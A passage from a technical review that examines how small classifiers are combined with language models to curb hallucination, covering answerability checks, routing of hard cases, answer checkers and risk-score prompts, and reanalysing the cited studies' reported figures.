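Yang and colleagues' RoBERTa-large may have been weaker than these, but it would take a gap of about 28 points to explain the result. If it was about as good as the public version, ChatGPT would have scored about 85 by copying every potential answer. It scored 57.7, so on that assumption it must have turned a correct answer or abstention into an error on at least 27% of questions. On the language-understanding tasks, ChatGPT overrode the classifier in only 3% of cases. Malformed output explains some of the difference. The instruction to reason step by step and the lack of a confidence score may also have encouraged overrides.

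The case for the method fails if the language model answers questions that the classifier has correctly marked as unanswerable, which may have happened here. Suppose RoBERTa-large correctly abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions, as RoBERTa-base does, and the prompt made each abstention clear to ChatGPT. Then ChatGPT answered at least 27% of all unanswerable questions despite a correct recommendation to abstain. Ordinary code that returned "no answer" whenever the classifier abstained would have prevented all of those errors.

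RoBERTa-large's high score depends on familiar data. On questions from other sources, deepset also reports exact-match scores of 84.4 for *New York Times* articles, 74.7 for Reddit posts, 72.5 for Amazon reviews and 35.9 for AdversarialQA, a deliberately difficult set. A language model might add more on unfamiliar data, but SuperContext's SQuAD 2.0 experiment used only familiar data.

### Newer language models without a classifier

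Newer language models can judge well whether a passage answers a question, as GPT-4o did in Abbes and colleagues' test, but they still don't reliably act on that judgement when asked to answer it.

AbstentionBench, the test by Kirichenko and colleagues, has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It puts SQuAD 2.0 in a group called "underspecified context", where the supplied text lacks a detail the question needs. Abstention on this group seems especially hard to improve through training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. As training went on, abstention improved on most other kinds of question but worsened on underspecified contexts, dropping sharply when the model was trained to follow instructions.

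More reasoning didn't help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues had a model called s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more problems, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. Reasoning models' working often included doubts, even when the final answer was definite. A system prompt (a standing instruction) describing when to abstain did help, increasing abstention without causing many more needless refusals. Any new test of a classifier should include a prompt like this as a baseline, because adding one takes almost no effort.

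Another language model graded these answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) still uses the benchmark, evaluating models on a sample of 8,220 of its questions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found large differences between reasoning models on maths problems with missing or impossible conditions. On a hard set, Qwen3-14B abstained on 54.2% of the unanswerable problems and a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 16.9%, although both had instructions to reply "I don't know" when information was missing. Qwen3-14B abstained on 82.3% of easier unanswerable word problems. In some failures, the model invented an answer, often from made-up figures. In others, it kept reasoning until it reached its limit of 10,000 tokens.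 When the researchers interrupted these unfinished attempts and asked for an answer, the models abstained at least once in more than half of them.

Results also depend on how closely the question relates to the text. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested a system that searches a collection of documents before answering. The system refused 99% of questions on subjects outside the collection but only 66% of unanswerable questions on subjects the collection covered. A test made up mostly of off-topic questions would therefore make such a system look safer than it is.

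High F1 scores can mislead in a similar way. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports F1 scores above 0.88 for Llama 3.1, a Mistral model and Qwen3 at detecting whether a question is answerable, when the models were only instructed to write "No answer" if the evidence was insufficient. In one setting, Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.896 and an accuracy of 0.832, which together imply that at least 72% of the questions belonged to the class that F1 measures. A program that put every question in that class would have an F1 of at least 0.84.

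### Systems with a separate answerability check

Several recent systems judge answerability in a separate step, and most use the result to decide whether the language model answers at all. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses an automatic rater to label whether the retrieved text contains enough information. Using these labels to choose which questions to answer reduced hallucinations by 2–10% among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered. The gain was modest partly because the models often hallucinated even when the text was sufficient, and an answerability check can't prevent those errors.

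*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes adapters for IBM's Granite models. Each adapter is a small group of extra weights that makes an 8-billion-parameter model perform one specific task. One adapter flags whether the passages can answer the user's latest question before the model writes a reply. *Activated LoRA* (2025) tested this adapter on SQuAD 2.0, where it caught 68.0% of unanswerable questions and correctly passed 87.2% of answerable ones. The much smaller RoBERTa-large did better in Abbes and colleagues' test, but they trained it on SQuAD 2.0, while IBM's adapter is meant for conversations with several turns.

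*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system with three components. A retriever finds documents in the language model's pretraining data, a classifier labels each one as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and a responder writes the answer. The responder trains only on answerable questions, so the system depends on the classifier to filter out unanswerable ones.

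Relying on a classifier this way is risky when the data change. *Signed but Steerable* measured how well different scores separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones on the same subject. On SQuAD, the best score was a small question-answering model's no-answer margin, which reflects how strongly the model prefers "no answer" to its best span. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for a model trained to judge how relevant a passage is to a search. On MS MARCO, a set of search questions, the relevance model did better, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.70 for the no-answer margin, so each model did best on the dataset it had trained on.

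These systems don't test SuperContext's arrangement, in which the language model receives the classifier's verdict and may override it. They suggest that developers who need fewer invented answers generally prefer to enforce the verdict.

### Reading answerability from the model's internal activity

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces numbers called activations. These can also indicate that a question is unanswerable, even when the model goes on to answer it, so they offer an alternative to an external classifier. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) looks for a pattern in the activations that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

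They averaged the activations for a set of unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for a set of answerable ones:

v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and position in the prompt, and v is the direction in which the two groups differ. They calculated v at many layers and positions and kept the one that, when added to the model's activations, most increased the probability of the answer "unanswerable". To classify a new question, they measure how far its activations lie along v and compare the result with a threshold. They need labelled examples to find v and set the threshold, but they don't change the model's weights.

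Lavi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the direction detected 83.6% of unanswerable questions with Llama and 81.9% with Gemma. A logistic regression trained on the same kind of activations did slightly better, at 87.0% and 86.4%. On new datasets, the regression's detection rate fell by 30.2% on average, while the direction's fell by 7.4%. Resetting the threshold for each new dataset recovered most of the remaining loss.

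Some of the apparent errors came from wrong labels in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and judged that 26 were mislabeled.

Adding the direction to the activations also makes the models abstain, but not selectively. At the strongest setting, they abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction is therefore much more useful for detecting unanswerable questions than for making a model abstain on all of them.

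Liu and colleagues got better results by intervening only when a reasoning model's activations showed signs that a maths problem was unanswerable. They then encouraged the model to abstain. Qwen3-14B's abstention on the hard set rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% and accuracy fell by about one point. This balance between abstention and accuracy is far better than SuperContext's, although the models and task differ.

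*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) gives reason for caution about the highest scores in this area. On SelfAware, a set of questions with no accompanying passage, a classifier reading the internal activity of five models reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, while one based on the models' confidence in their answers reached only 0.54 to 0.67. But a simple program that used only the words in the question scored 0.87, because many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical or speculative and easy to recognise by their wording.

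Wagner then used CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The wording was much less predictive here, with an AUC of 0.59. The classifier trained on internal activity scored 0.69 to 0.73, and a direction like Lavi and colleagues' scored 0.74 to 0.78. Asking the models directly whether a question contained a false assumption scored at most 0.67. Internal activity contains useful information, but much less than the SelfAware results suggest.

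One of Wagner's experiments is close to the idea behind SuperContext because it uses a classifier's output to change the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B received 120 questions with a false assumption and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, it never challenged a false assumption. With an added instruction to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the flawed questions but also 57% of the sound ones. Wagner then added the instruction only to the 35% of questions that the internal classifier rated most likely to contain a false assumption, and the model challenged 42% of the flawed questions and 14% of the sound ones.

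This raised the precision of the challenges from 56% to 75% by the usual definition, a smaller improvement than the rough tripling Wagner reports. The system still missed more than half of the false assumptions, and some of its challenges gave the wrong correction.

These methods also require the model's activations. Developers can get these for open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but usually not for models they can only use through a company's servers. For those models, an external classifier or a second call to the language model is the practical way to add an answerability check.

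## Sending only hard cases to the language model, and checking its answers

The classifier can answer the cases it is confident about and pass only the rest to the language model, often with a shortlist of likely labels. By contrast, when the classifier's prediction is added to the prompt as a reference, the language model still answers every case, including those the classifier would almost certainly get right. Alternatively, a small model can score the language model's finished answer, and the system uses the score to keep, withhold or reverse it.

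### Passing on the hard cases

In *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the hard cases in information extraction, the task of finding names, relationships and events in text. One of their examples begins "We have fought every institution, every law firm". The small model labelled "fought" as an attack. The language model corrected this to no event, because nobody in the sentence uses physical violence.

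Corrections like this were common when the small model had low confidence, but the language model made the results worse when the small model's confidence was high. Most words in a text are not names or events. Small models learn to dismiss these words easily, while the language models tended to label some of them as names or events. In ACE05, a set of news texts labelled with events, there were 44 non-events for every event among cases where the small model's confidence was above 0.9. The ratio was 1.36 to one when confidence was below 0.6, so the language model had far fewer chances to invent an event.

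The method, called filter-then-rerank, first uses a fine-tuned small model to give each candidate word or phrase a probability for every label. If the most likely label's probability is above a threshold, that label is final. Otherwise the system writes a multiple-choice question from the three most likely labels, adding "none" if it isn't already there. For the name "The New Yorker", the choices are a broadcast programme, a piece of writing, a media organisation or no known type. The prompt includes four solved questions as examples, and the language model writes out its reasoning before picking a letter.

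The table shows how F1 changed on the cases that the small model passed on.

| Dataset | GPT-4: share passed on | GPT-4: F1 before / after | InstructGPT: share passed on | InstructGPT: F1 before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewNERD (names) | 3.2% | 31.9 / 40.7 | 3.3% | 31.4 / 28.3 |
| TACREV (relationships) | 9.1% | 25.3 / 43.0 | 7.1% | 33.8 / 43.4 |
| ACE05 (events) | 1.6% | 31.1 / 57.9 | 0.5% | 35.6 / 55.7 |

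InstructGPT raised F1 by an average of 2.4 points across all cases. The system took 80% to 90% less money and time than prompting the language model with demonstrations for every sentence.

InstructGPT lowered F1 on the names it received, yet Ma and colleagues report that it did better than GPT-4 on names overall. Both results are possible because removing a group of predictions raises overall F1 if the percentage of them that are correct is less than half the overall F1. With an overall F1 of about 62, removing any group that is less than about 31% correct raises the overall score, even if F1 on the hard cases falls. InstructGPT mostly removed false names, while GPT-4 found more true ones, so a developer who wants fewer false names might prefer InstructGPT's behaviour.

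They also removed parts of the system one after another. With GPT-4 and a filter made of several small models, the full system scored 63.6 on names, 75.9 on relationships and 67.8 on events, which is 1.0 to 1.8 points above the small models alone. Without the solved examples and the shortlist, it scored 62.4, 73.8 and 66.5, no better than the small models. When GPT-4 then judged every case instead of only the hard ones, the scores fell to 12.5, 59.9 and 5.4. GPT-4 is an old model and had no solved examples or shortlist in that last test, but the drop shows how much harm a language model can do on cases that are easy for a classifier.

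### Where to set the threshold

A higher threshold sends more cases to the language model. Suppose a classifier and a language model each get 878 of 1,000 cases right, but not the same 878.

| Classifier's confidence | Cases | Classifier right | Language model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 600 | 582 | 558 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 176 | 172 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 120 | 84 | 96 |
| Below 0.60 | 80 | 36 | 52 |

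With a threshold of 0.60, the system makes 80 language model calls and gets 894 cases right. With a threshold of 0.80, it makes 200 calls and gets 906 right. Raising the threshold to 0.95 doubles the calls to 400, but the system gets only 902 right because the classifier is slightly more accurate than the language model on the extra cases. The best threshold is where the two models are equally accurate, or lower if each call is expensive.

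The small model's low confidence alone doesn't make a case worth sending to the language model, which may get it wrong too. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) therefore uses AUC to measure how well low confidence predicts cases that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right.

Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an LLM*, tested a threshold on the task of classifying emotions in conversation. Their classifier combines several decision-tree models, and the language model is GPT-4o-mini.

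| Dataset | Share passed on | Classifier alone, F1 | GPT-4o-mini alone, F1 | Combined, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 18.8% | 59.5 | 53.6 | 62.0 |
| MELD | 40.9% | 56.1 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| CMU-MOSI | 58.6% | 72.5 | 81.4 | 82.4 |

The combination beat both models on every dataset, but the one-point gain on CMU-MOSI could easily be due to chance. Udayagiri and colleagues also chose each threshold by its score on the test data, which favours the combination. They estimate that it costs $61 to $85 per million utterances, compared with $99 to $170 for GPT-4o-mini alone. The IEMOCAP figure of $82 looks too high, since 18.8% of a $170 bill plus $10 for the classifier is about $42.

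Routing fails when confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) describes an empathy task on which a model gave 78% of items a confidence of at least 0.9 but labelled only 38.3% of those items correctly. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), an automated pipeline for deciding appeals rated its confidence "high" on 70% of the cases it got right and 64% of those it got wrong. A threshold on either score would miss most of the errors.

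Language models that state their confidence can have the same problem. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) paired small and large language models to grade students' work. With Claude models, the pair matched the large model's agreement score at 76% lower cost. With Gemini, the small model's confidence was almost always near the maximum, so the system couldn't use it to choose which cases to pass to the large model. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that routing questions between an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama by calibrated confidence worked better than routing by raw confidence on every dataset tested.

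### Recognising what a user wants

Customer-service chatbots sort requests into intents, such as tracking an order or returning a mattress. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the intents. Assigning an intent to one of these is similar to answering an unanswerable question, so this task comes closer to measuring hallucination than sentiment classification does.

*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) measures the classifier's uncertainty by running it several times on the same request. Each run differs slightly because the classifier keeps using dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The paper describes its measure as the variance of the predictions, but it actually counts how many different labels appear. If all the runs agree, the classifier's label stands. If they disagree, the request goes to the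 language model, up to a limit. A request apparently stays with the classifier when the number of different labels reaches half the number of runs, which would keep some of the most uncertain requests away from the language model.

The experiments used six datasets of real requests. In one, the test requests came from a different source than the training data. The table shows results with Claude 3 Haiku.

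| System | F1, five familiar datasets | F1, unfamiliar dataset | Average time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69.8 | 45.9 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 76.0 | 61.9 | 2.35 |
| Combined, 5 runs | 72.2 | 47.3 | 0.75 |
| Combined, 10 runs | 73.7 | 48.9 | 1.01 |
| Combined, 20 runs | 74.0 | 48.5 | 1.29 |

Arora and colleagues summarise the result as accuracy within about 2% of the language model's at half the delay. That holds for the familiar datasets, where 20 runs of the classifier closed about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between it and Haiku. On the unfamiliar dataset, they closed only a sixth of the gap. The classifier evidently gave the same wrong label in run after run, so the system didn't send those cases to Haiku.

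Haiku alone also missed many out-of-scope requests. It caught 60% of them on average, and only 2 of the 56 in the unfamiliar dataset.

UDRIL, described in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025), uses a different uncertainty score. It measures how poorly the classifier's internal representation of a new request can be reconstructed from the training requests. A high score means the request is unlike anything in the training data. This is a more direct test for unfamiliar requests than checking whether the classifier's predictions agree with each other.

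Requests with a high score go to Llama 3.1 8B, which receives descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents and either picks one or rejects them all. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on about five requests per intent. Each request appeared twice in the training data, once with the classifier's three candidates and once with three wrong intents that Llama should reject. Llama could therefore learn to reject without seeing any real out-of-scope requests.

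They tested three public datasets and 6,492 requests to their own company's system. The table gives F1 scores.

| Share passed to Llama | Public data, untuned | Public data, fine-tuned | Company data, untuned | Company data, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.7 | 72.2 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Moderate | 62.4 | 75.2 | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 62.8 | 76.1 | 79.0 | 85.3 |
| All | 62.3 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 85.0 |

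On the same public datasets, Arora and colleagues' combination with Haiku scored 72.5. UDRIL's advantage depends on fine-tuning. On the company data, the untuned Llama hurt performance more each time its share of requests increased. The harm was greater in information extraction when GPT-4 judged every case.

The uncertainty score worked well, sending Llama 70% to 96% of the out-of-scope requests in one public dataset and 84% to 98% in another, depending on the threshold. But Llama still had to reject them. When it received all the company's requests, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope requests it caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. The system could have handled about half of the requests that Llama rejected.

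In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) varied the length of the shortlist. They trained BERT five times on ten examples per intent and sent an utterance to the language model when the five versions gave it very different probabilities. The shortlist starts with the most likely intent and grows until the probabilities add up to at least 0.85. For example, it includes four intents if the top probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.08, but only two if the top probabilities are 0.80 and 0.06.

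This cut the number of intents in the prompt by about 80% for television dialogue, which had 30 intents, and by about 50% for conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, which had eight. The results below are for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| System | Television: accuracy, in-scope only | Television: F1, out-of-scope | Hospital: accuracy, all utterances | Hospital: F1, out-of-scope |
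|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 10.5 | 49.4 | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 41.2 | 35.1 | 78.8 | 35.9 |
| Routing, all intents listed | 41.4 | 28.5 | 79.4 | 33.3 |
| Routing, shortlist | 41.7 | 29.5 | 81.9 | 45.0 |

The hospital results look promising but come from only 160 test utterances, of which the shortlist system got five more right than DeepSeek-R1 alone. On television dialogue, the system was worse at finding out-of-scope utterances than either model by itself. BERT's higher score there is unimpressive, because about 38% of the utterances were out of scope, so a program that rejected every utterance would score about 55.

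The time savings are clearer. The average time per hospital utterance fell from 4.04 to 2.24 seconds with Llama 3 70B and from 1.93 to 1.10 seconds with Mixtral.

### What a shortlist rules out

Even when given a shortlist, the language model can write a label that isn't on it, or a sentence explaining why none fits. To prevent this, a developer can restrict the words the model can produce, or check the output in ordinary code and discard anything invalid. Udayagiri and colleagues' system uses the classifier's label when it can't parse GPT-4o-mini's answer, so an invented label never reaches the user.

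A language model restricted to a list of answers can still choose a wrong one. Ma and colleagues give an example in which the model had to classify the word "of" in a sentence about an art school. It correctly explained that "of" is a preposition and concluded that the word fitted no known type, but it chose the letter for "organisation", even though "none" was also on the list. In another case, it classified "died" as a person.

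A shortlist also prevents the language model from choosing the right label if the classifier left it off. In Castillo-López and colleagues' tests, the shortlist included the right intent slightly more than 90% of the time. If a system sends the language model 200 cases and the right label is missing from 20 of the shortlists, even a perfect model can get no more than 180 right. In the other 20, it has to give a wrong answer unless it is allowed to reject every label. If the prompt instead gives the classifier's prediction as a reference, the language model can still choose any label.

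The developer can use conformal prediction to set in advance how often the shortlist will miss the right label. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson, 2025) uses this technique to build its shortlists. In the simplest version, the developer takes labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on and finds the probability cut-off that would keep the right label on the list for 95% of them. For a new case, every label above the cut-off goes on the list. If there is only one, the system uses it without calling the language model. The 95% is an average over cases like the labelled examples, so it may not hold for each label separately or on unfamiliar data.

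Pantelidis and colleagues used a simple word-frequency classifier to shortlist labels for Llama 3.1. The shortlist reduced the number of demonstrations by up to 34% and the length of the prompt by up to 25%. On news topics and encyclopedia categories, accuracy was about the same as with well-chosen demonstrations of every label. The clearest gain was on GoEmotions, which has 27 emotions, some of them rare. Their scores, like those for SuperICL, count invented labels as ordinary mistakes.

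### Checking a finished answer

When the answer is a sentence or a summary, there are no labels to shortlist, but a small model can compare the finished text with its source. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) does this with two existing inference models, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large. It divides the source and the answer into blocks of 320 tokens, and each model estimates whether a block of the source supports or contradicts a block of the answer. A much simpler classifier combines these estimates with the lengths of the texts and the number of words they share to give a calibrated probability that the answer is hallucinated. The checker needs only the two texts, so it works with any language model, including one whose weights are private.

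The test data came from HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and non-hallucinated outputs. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the checker flagged. The last column shows precision when the checker gives no verdict on the roughly 10% of answers for which its confidence is lowest.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision after setting aside about 10% |
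|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71.2 | 85.1 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| Answers to questions | 98.4 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| Dialogue | 70.6 | 77.6 | 73.9 | 78.3 |

These figures imply that half of the test answers were hallucinated, which would be far too high a rate for a real system. If only 50 of 1,000 summaries contained something unsupported, a checker with the same error rates would catch about 43 of them but also flag about 327 sound summaries, so nearly nine out of ten warnings would be false. Among 1,000 answers to questions with the same share unsupported, it would catch 49 and wrongly flag about 15, which is much more usable.

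The question-answering score may be too high. If invented answers in the dataset tend to be longer than real ones, the classifier could detect them partly by length. Goswami and Kurra tested the effect of removing length and word overlap only on summaries, where F1 fell by 1.3 points. They seem to have fitted the calibration on the same predictions they used to measure it, so the reported calibration errors of 0.5 to 1.3 points are probably too low. They didn't measure how long the checker takes to run, or test it on the irrelevant passages that real search systems often return.

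### Withholding or reversing an answer

When there are only two possible answers, a system can either withhold a doubtful answer or switch it to the other one. In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a language model's legal verdict was correct. The language model first judges thousands of past cases with known outcomes. The small network then learns to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, using the language model's internal activity as it produced the first word of each verdict. For a new case, the "refrain" setting replaces a doubtful verdict with "not sure", and the "reverse" setting switches it to the opposite verdict.

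One task was to predict whether India's Supreme Court accepted or rejected an appeal. Llama 3.1 8B alone was right 54.84% of the time. With the best version of the detector, accuracy rose to 74.85% when the system reversed the answers the detector flagged. When it withheld those answers instead, the system answered 43.44% of cases and was right in 84.52% of them.

| System | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
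|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 548 | 452 | 0 |
| Refrain | 367 | 67 | 566 |
| Reverse | 749 | 251 | 0 |

The detector caught 85% of Llama's wrong verdicts but also flagged 34% of its right ones. Reversing the flagged verdicts raises accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong, and here about two-thirds were. If a better language model were right on 950 of 1,000 cases, the same detector would flag 43 wrong verdicts and 324 right ones, and reversing them all would lower accuracy from 95% to 67%. A developer would have to retrain the detector, or at least raise its threshold, whenever the language model improved.

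I also doubt that this gain comes mostly from detecting errors. Llama was barely better than guessing, so the detector may instead have learned to predict the court's decision from Llama's representation of the case. The obvious comparison is an ordinary classifier trained on the same 5,082 cases, but Santra and colleagues compare their systems only with the language models on their own.

The paper's other task, predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, shows why simple baselines are needed. The three language models scored between 54% and 61%, while a program that always answered "violation" would have scored 66%. With reversal, the best version reached 75%.

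In *ProbPlug*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use the model's internal activity to estimate whether a yes-or-no answer is correct. Their small network takes as input the activity at the last word from every layer of Qwen3-8B and learns how much weight to give each layer. They trained it to judge Qwen's answers about spam text messages, then tried it on other tasks without further training.

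| Task | F1, Qwen3-8B alone | F1, with ProbPlug | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages (trained on this task) | 88.5 | 94.8 | 1.3 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 88.8 | 88.5 | 12.5 |
| Toxic comments | 81.1 | 81.7 | 6.5 |
| Civil Comments | 66.9 | 67.2 | 15.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 94.4 | 94.7 | 4.1 |

ProbPlug improved F1 by more than six points on spam and by less than one point, or not at all, on everything else. Its scores still ranked answers on the new tasks slightly better than Qwen's own word probabilities did, so they could help select cases for a person to review. But its estimates were off by 12 to 16 points on average, which makes them a poor basis for withholding answers at a fixed threshold. A developer would need labelled examples from the new task to correct them, just as with an ordinary classifier.

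Both detectors need the language model's internal activity, so they work only with open models. The same limit applies to *HADEMIF* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which acts while the model is generating text. It uses two small networks to estimate whether the next word is a hallucination and adjust the probabilities of the possible words accordingly. The networks add less than 2% to the model's parameters. They reduced average calibration error by up to 51%, but this does not mean they halved the number of false statements.

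### Compared with a reference prediction

The arrangements differ most in which model makes the final decision.

| | Reference prediction in the prompt | Routing with a shortlist | Check on the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Language model | Classifier on confident cases, language model on the rest | Checker, which can overrule the language model |
| Language model calls per 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 200 in the worked example | 1,000, plus any retries |
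| Errors it can stop | Wrong labels, if the language model accepts a correct prediction | Language model errors on easy cases, and invented labels if code restricts the output | Unsupported statements and wrong answers that the checker recognises |
| Main new risk | The language model copies a wrong prediction or overrides a right one | The classifier is confidently wrong, or leaves the right label off the list | The checker withholds or reverses a right answer |

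For tasks with a fixed set of labels, routing clearly costs less. It also reduces unsupported explanations, because the language model writes nothing about the cases it doesn't receive. On unfamiliar data, though, a reference prediction lets the language model give a different answer from a confident classifier, while routing doesn't. UDRIL's score for unfamiliar requests is one way to restore that possibility.

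For written answers, a checker can stop errors that the other two arrangements miss, such as a false detail in the answer to an answerable question. A developer could use an answerability classifier to block some questions and a checker to examine the answers to the rest. Each would sometimes block a good answer. If the classifier blocks 10% of answerable questions and the checker rejects 10% of the remaining correct answers, users lose 19% of the correct answers they would otherwise have received.

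None of these studies tests all three arrangements on the same data. For future work, Castillo-López and colleagues suggest putting BERT's probabilities in the prompt, which would let researchers directly compare a shortlist with a reference prediction.

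## Giving the language model a risk score: credit and clinical records

Two studies from 2026 put a classifier's prediction in the prompt of a much newer language model than SuperICL or SuperContext used. One predicted credit-card default, and the other predicted whether lung cancer had spread. In both, the classifier estimated a person's risk, and the language model received this estimate with the person's record and made its own estimate. Both studies measured prediction, but neither compared how often the language model invented something with and without the classifier, so they provide only indirect evidence about hallucination.

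### Predicting credit-card default

In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) used the records of 30,000 credit-card clients, 22.1% of whom defaulted. Each record has 23 fields, such as age, credit limit, recent bills and how late the client's payments were. They trained a random forest on 24,000 clients and compared it with Claude Sonnet 5 on 2,000 others.

Each prompt gave Sonnet 5 12 solved examples and up to 20 new clients, and the model returned a label and a probability of default for each new client. In the combined version, each client's line ended with the forest's probability and yes-or-no decision, and the instruction was to "Combine RF's opinion with the features to decide". This version showed only the eight fields with the highest importance in the forest. Its solved examples included the forest's out-of-bag predictions, which avoided the weakness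 in SuperICL's demonstrations.

In the table, the last two columns are client counts worked out from the published recall, precision and F1.

| Model | AUC | F1 | Defaulters caught, of 442 | Others wrongly flagged, of 1,558 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, all fields | 0.719 | 0.498 | 209 | 189 |
| Sonnet 5, eight fields | 0.723 | 0.529 | 240 | 226 |
| Random forest | 0.790 | 0.479 | 165 | 82 |
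| Sonnet 5, eight fields and the forest's prediction | 0.782 | 0.524 | 217 | 169 |
| Sonnet 5, eight fields and three classifiers' predictions | 0.776 | 0.510 | 197 | 134 |

Datta and Prahallad recommend the combination because it ranks clients about as well as the forest and has much higher recall (0.491 compared with 0.373). But the ranking was slightly worse with Sonnet 5 added than with the forest alone, and the difference in AUC was statistically significant.

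Sonnet 5 caught more defaulters with the eight fields alone than with the forest's prediction added, so the prediction didn't explain the higher recall either. F1 was also marginally higher without it. Adding the prediction improved the ranking but made Sonnet 5 less likely to flag people.

Giving the language model predictions from three classifiers worked no better than giving it the forest's alone, and recall fell significantly. Using several classifiers had helped in Ensemble SuperICL, but here all three were trained on the same fields and tended to miss the same defaulters.

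Datta and Prahallad also tried telling Sonnet 5 to act as a trained random forest, listing the forest's most important fields, or both. None of these significantly changed recall, F1 or AUC. This isn't surprising, since the name of a method contains nothing that the forest learned from its 24,000 clients. Using the forest to choose the solved examples lowered F1 from 0.498 to 0.441 when the examples were borderline cases, and to 0.469 when they were very clear ones.

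All these results come from one language model, one dataset and one set of examples per condition. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of test clients but not the choice of examples, which made a large difference in SuperICL's tests.

### Whether a lower threshold would do the same

The forest labels a client a defaulter when it estimates the probability of default to be at least 0.5. Most people don't default, so few clients reach that level, and the forest flagged only about 247 of the 2,000. With the forest's prediction in its prompt, Sonnet 5 flagged about 386. A model that flags more people will usually catch more defaulters, even if it is no better at ranking clients by risk. A lender can also make the forest flag more people by lowering its threshold.

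The combination caught 52 more defaulters than the forest and wrongly flagged 87 more clients. This is worthwhile if missing a defaulter costs the lender at least 1.7 times as much as a wrong flag. But at that ratio, the lender should flag anyone whose calibrated probability of default is above 1/(1 + 1.7), or about 0.37, so the forest's threshold of 0.5 would already have been too high.

Datta and Prahallad don't report results for other thresholds, but they did test class weighting, which makes each defaulter count for more during training and has a similar effect. On all 6,000 test clients, it raised the forest's F1 from 0.458 to 0.538, higher than any version of Sonnet 5 scored. They say this forest also had the highest recall of the five versions they trained, so its recall was at least 0.561, compared with 0.491 for the combination. The ordinary forest did slightly worse on the 6,000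 clients than on the 2,000, so easier test clients don't explain the difference.

Another version of the forest, trained on extra copies of the defaulters' records, had a recall of 0.561 and a precision of about 0.515. Sonnet 5 with eight fields had similar results, with a recall of 0.543 and a precision of 0.515, so the gain in recall doesn't require a language model.

Sonnet 5 may have flagged more people partly because half of its 12 solved examples were defaulters, while the real default rate was 22.1%. If its estimates reflected the mix in the examples, they would be too high for everyone. A classifier trained on equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters and used with a threshold of 0.5 in effect flags anyone whose actual risk is above the real default rate.

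Medical studies show how much the threshold matters. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared XGBoost, another classifier built from decision trees, with GPT-5.3 Instant at predicting which of 435 intensive-care patients with a brain haemorrhage would die. GPT-5.3 Instant received the same 18 measurements as XGBoost but no solved examples.

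| Model and threshold | Deaths predicted, of 86 | Survivors wrongly flagged, of 349 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 0.5 | 50 | 17 | 0.913 |
| XGBoost, 0.16 | 71 | 60 | 0.913 |
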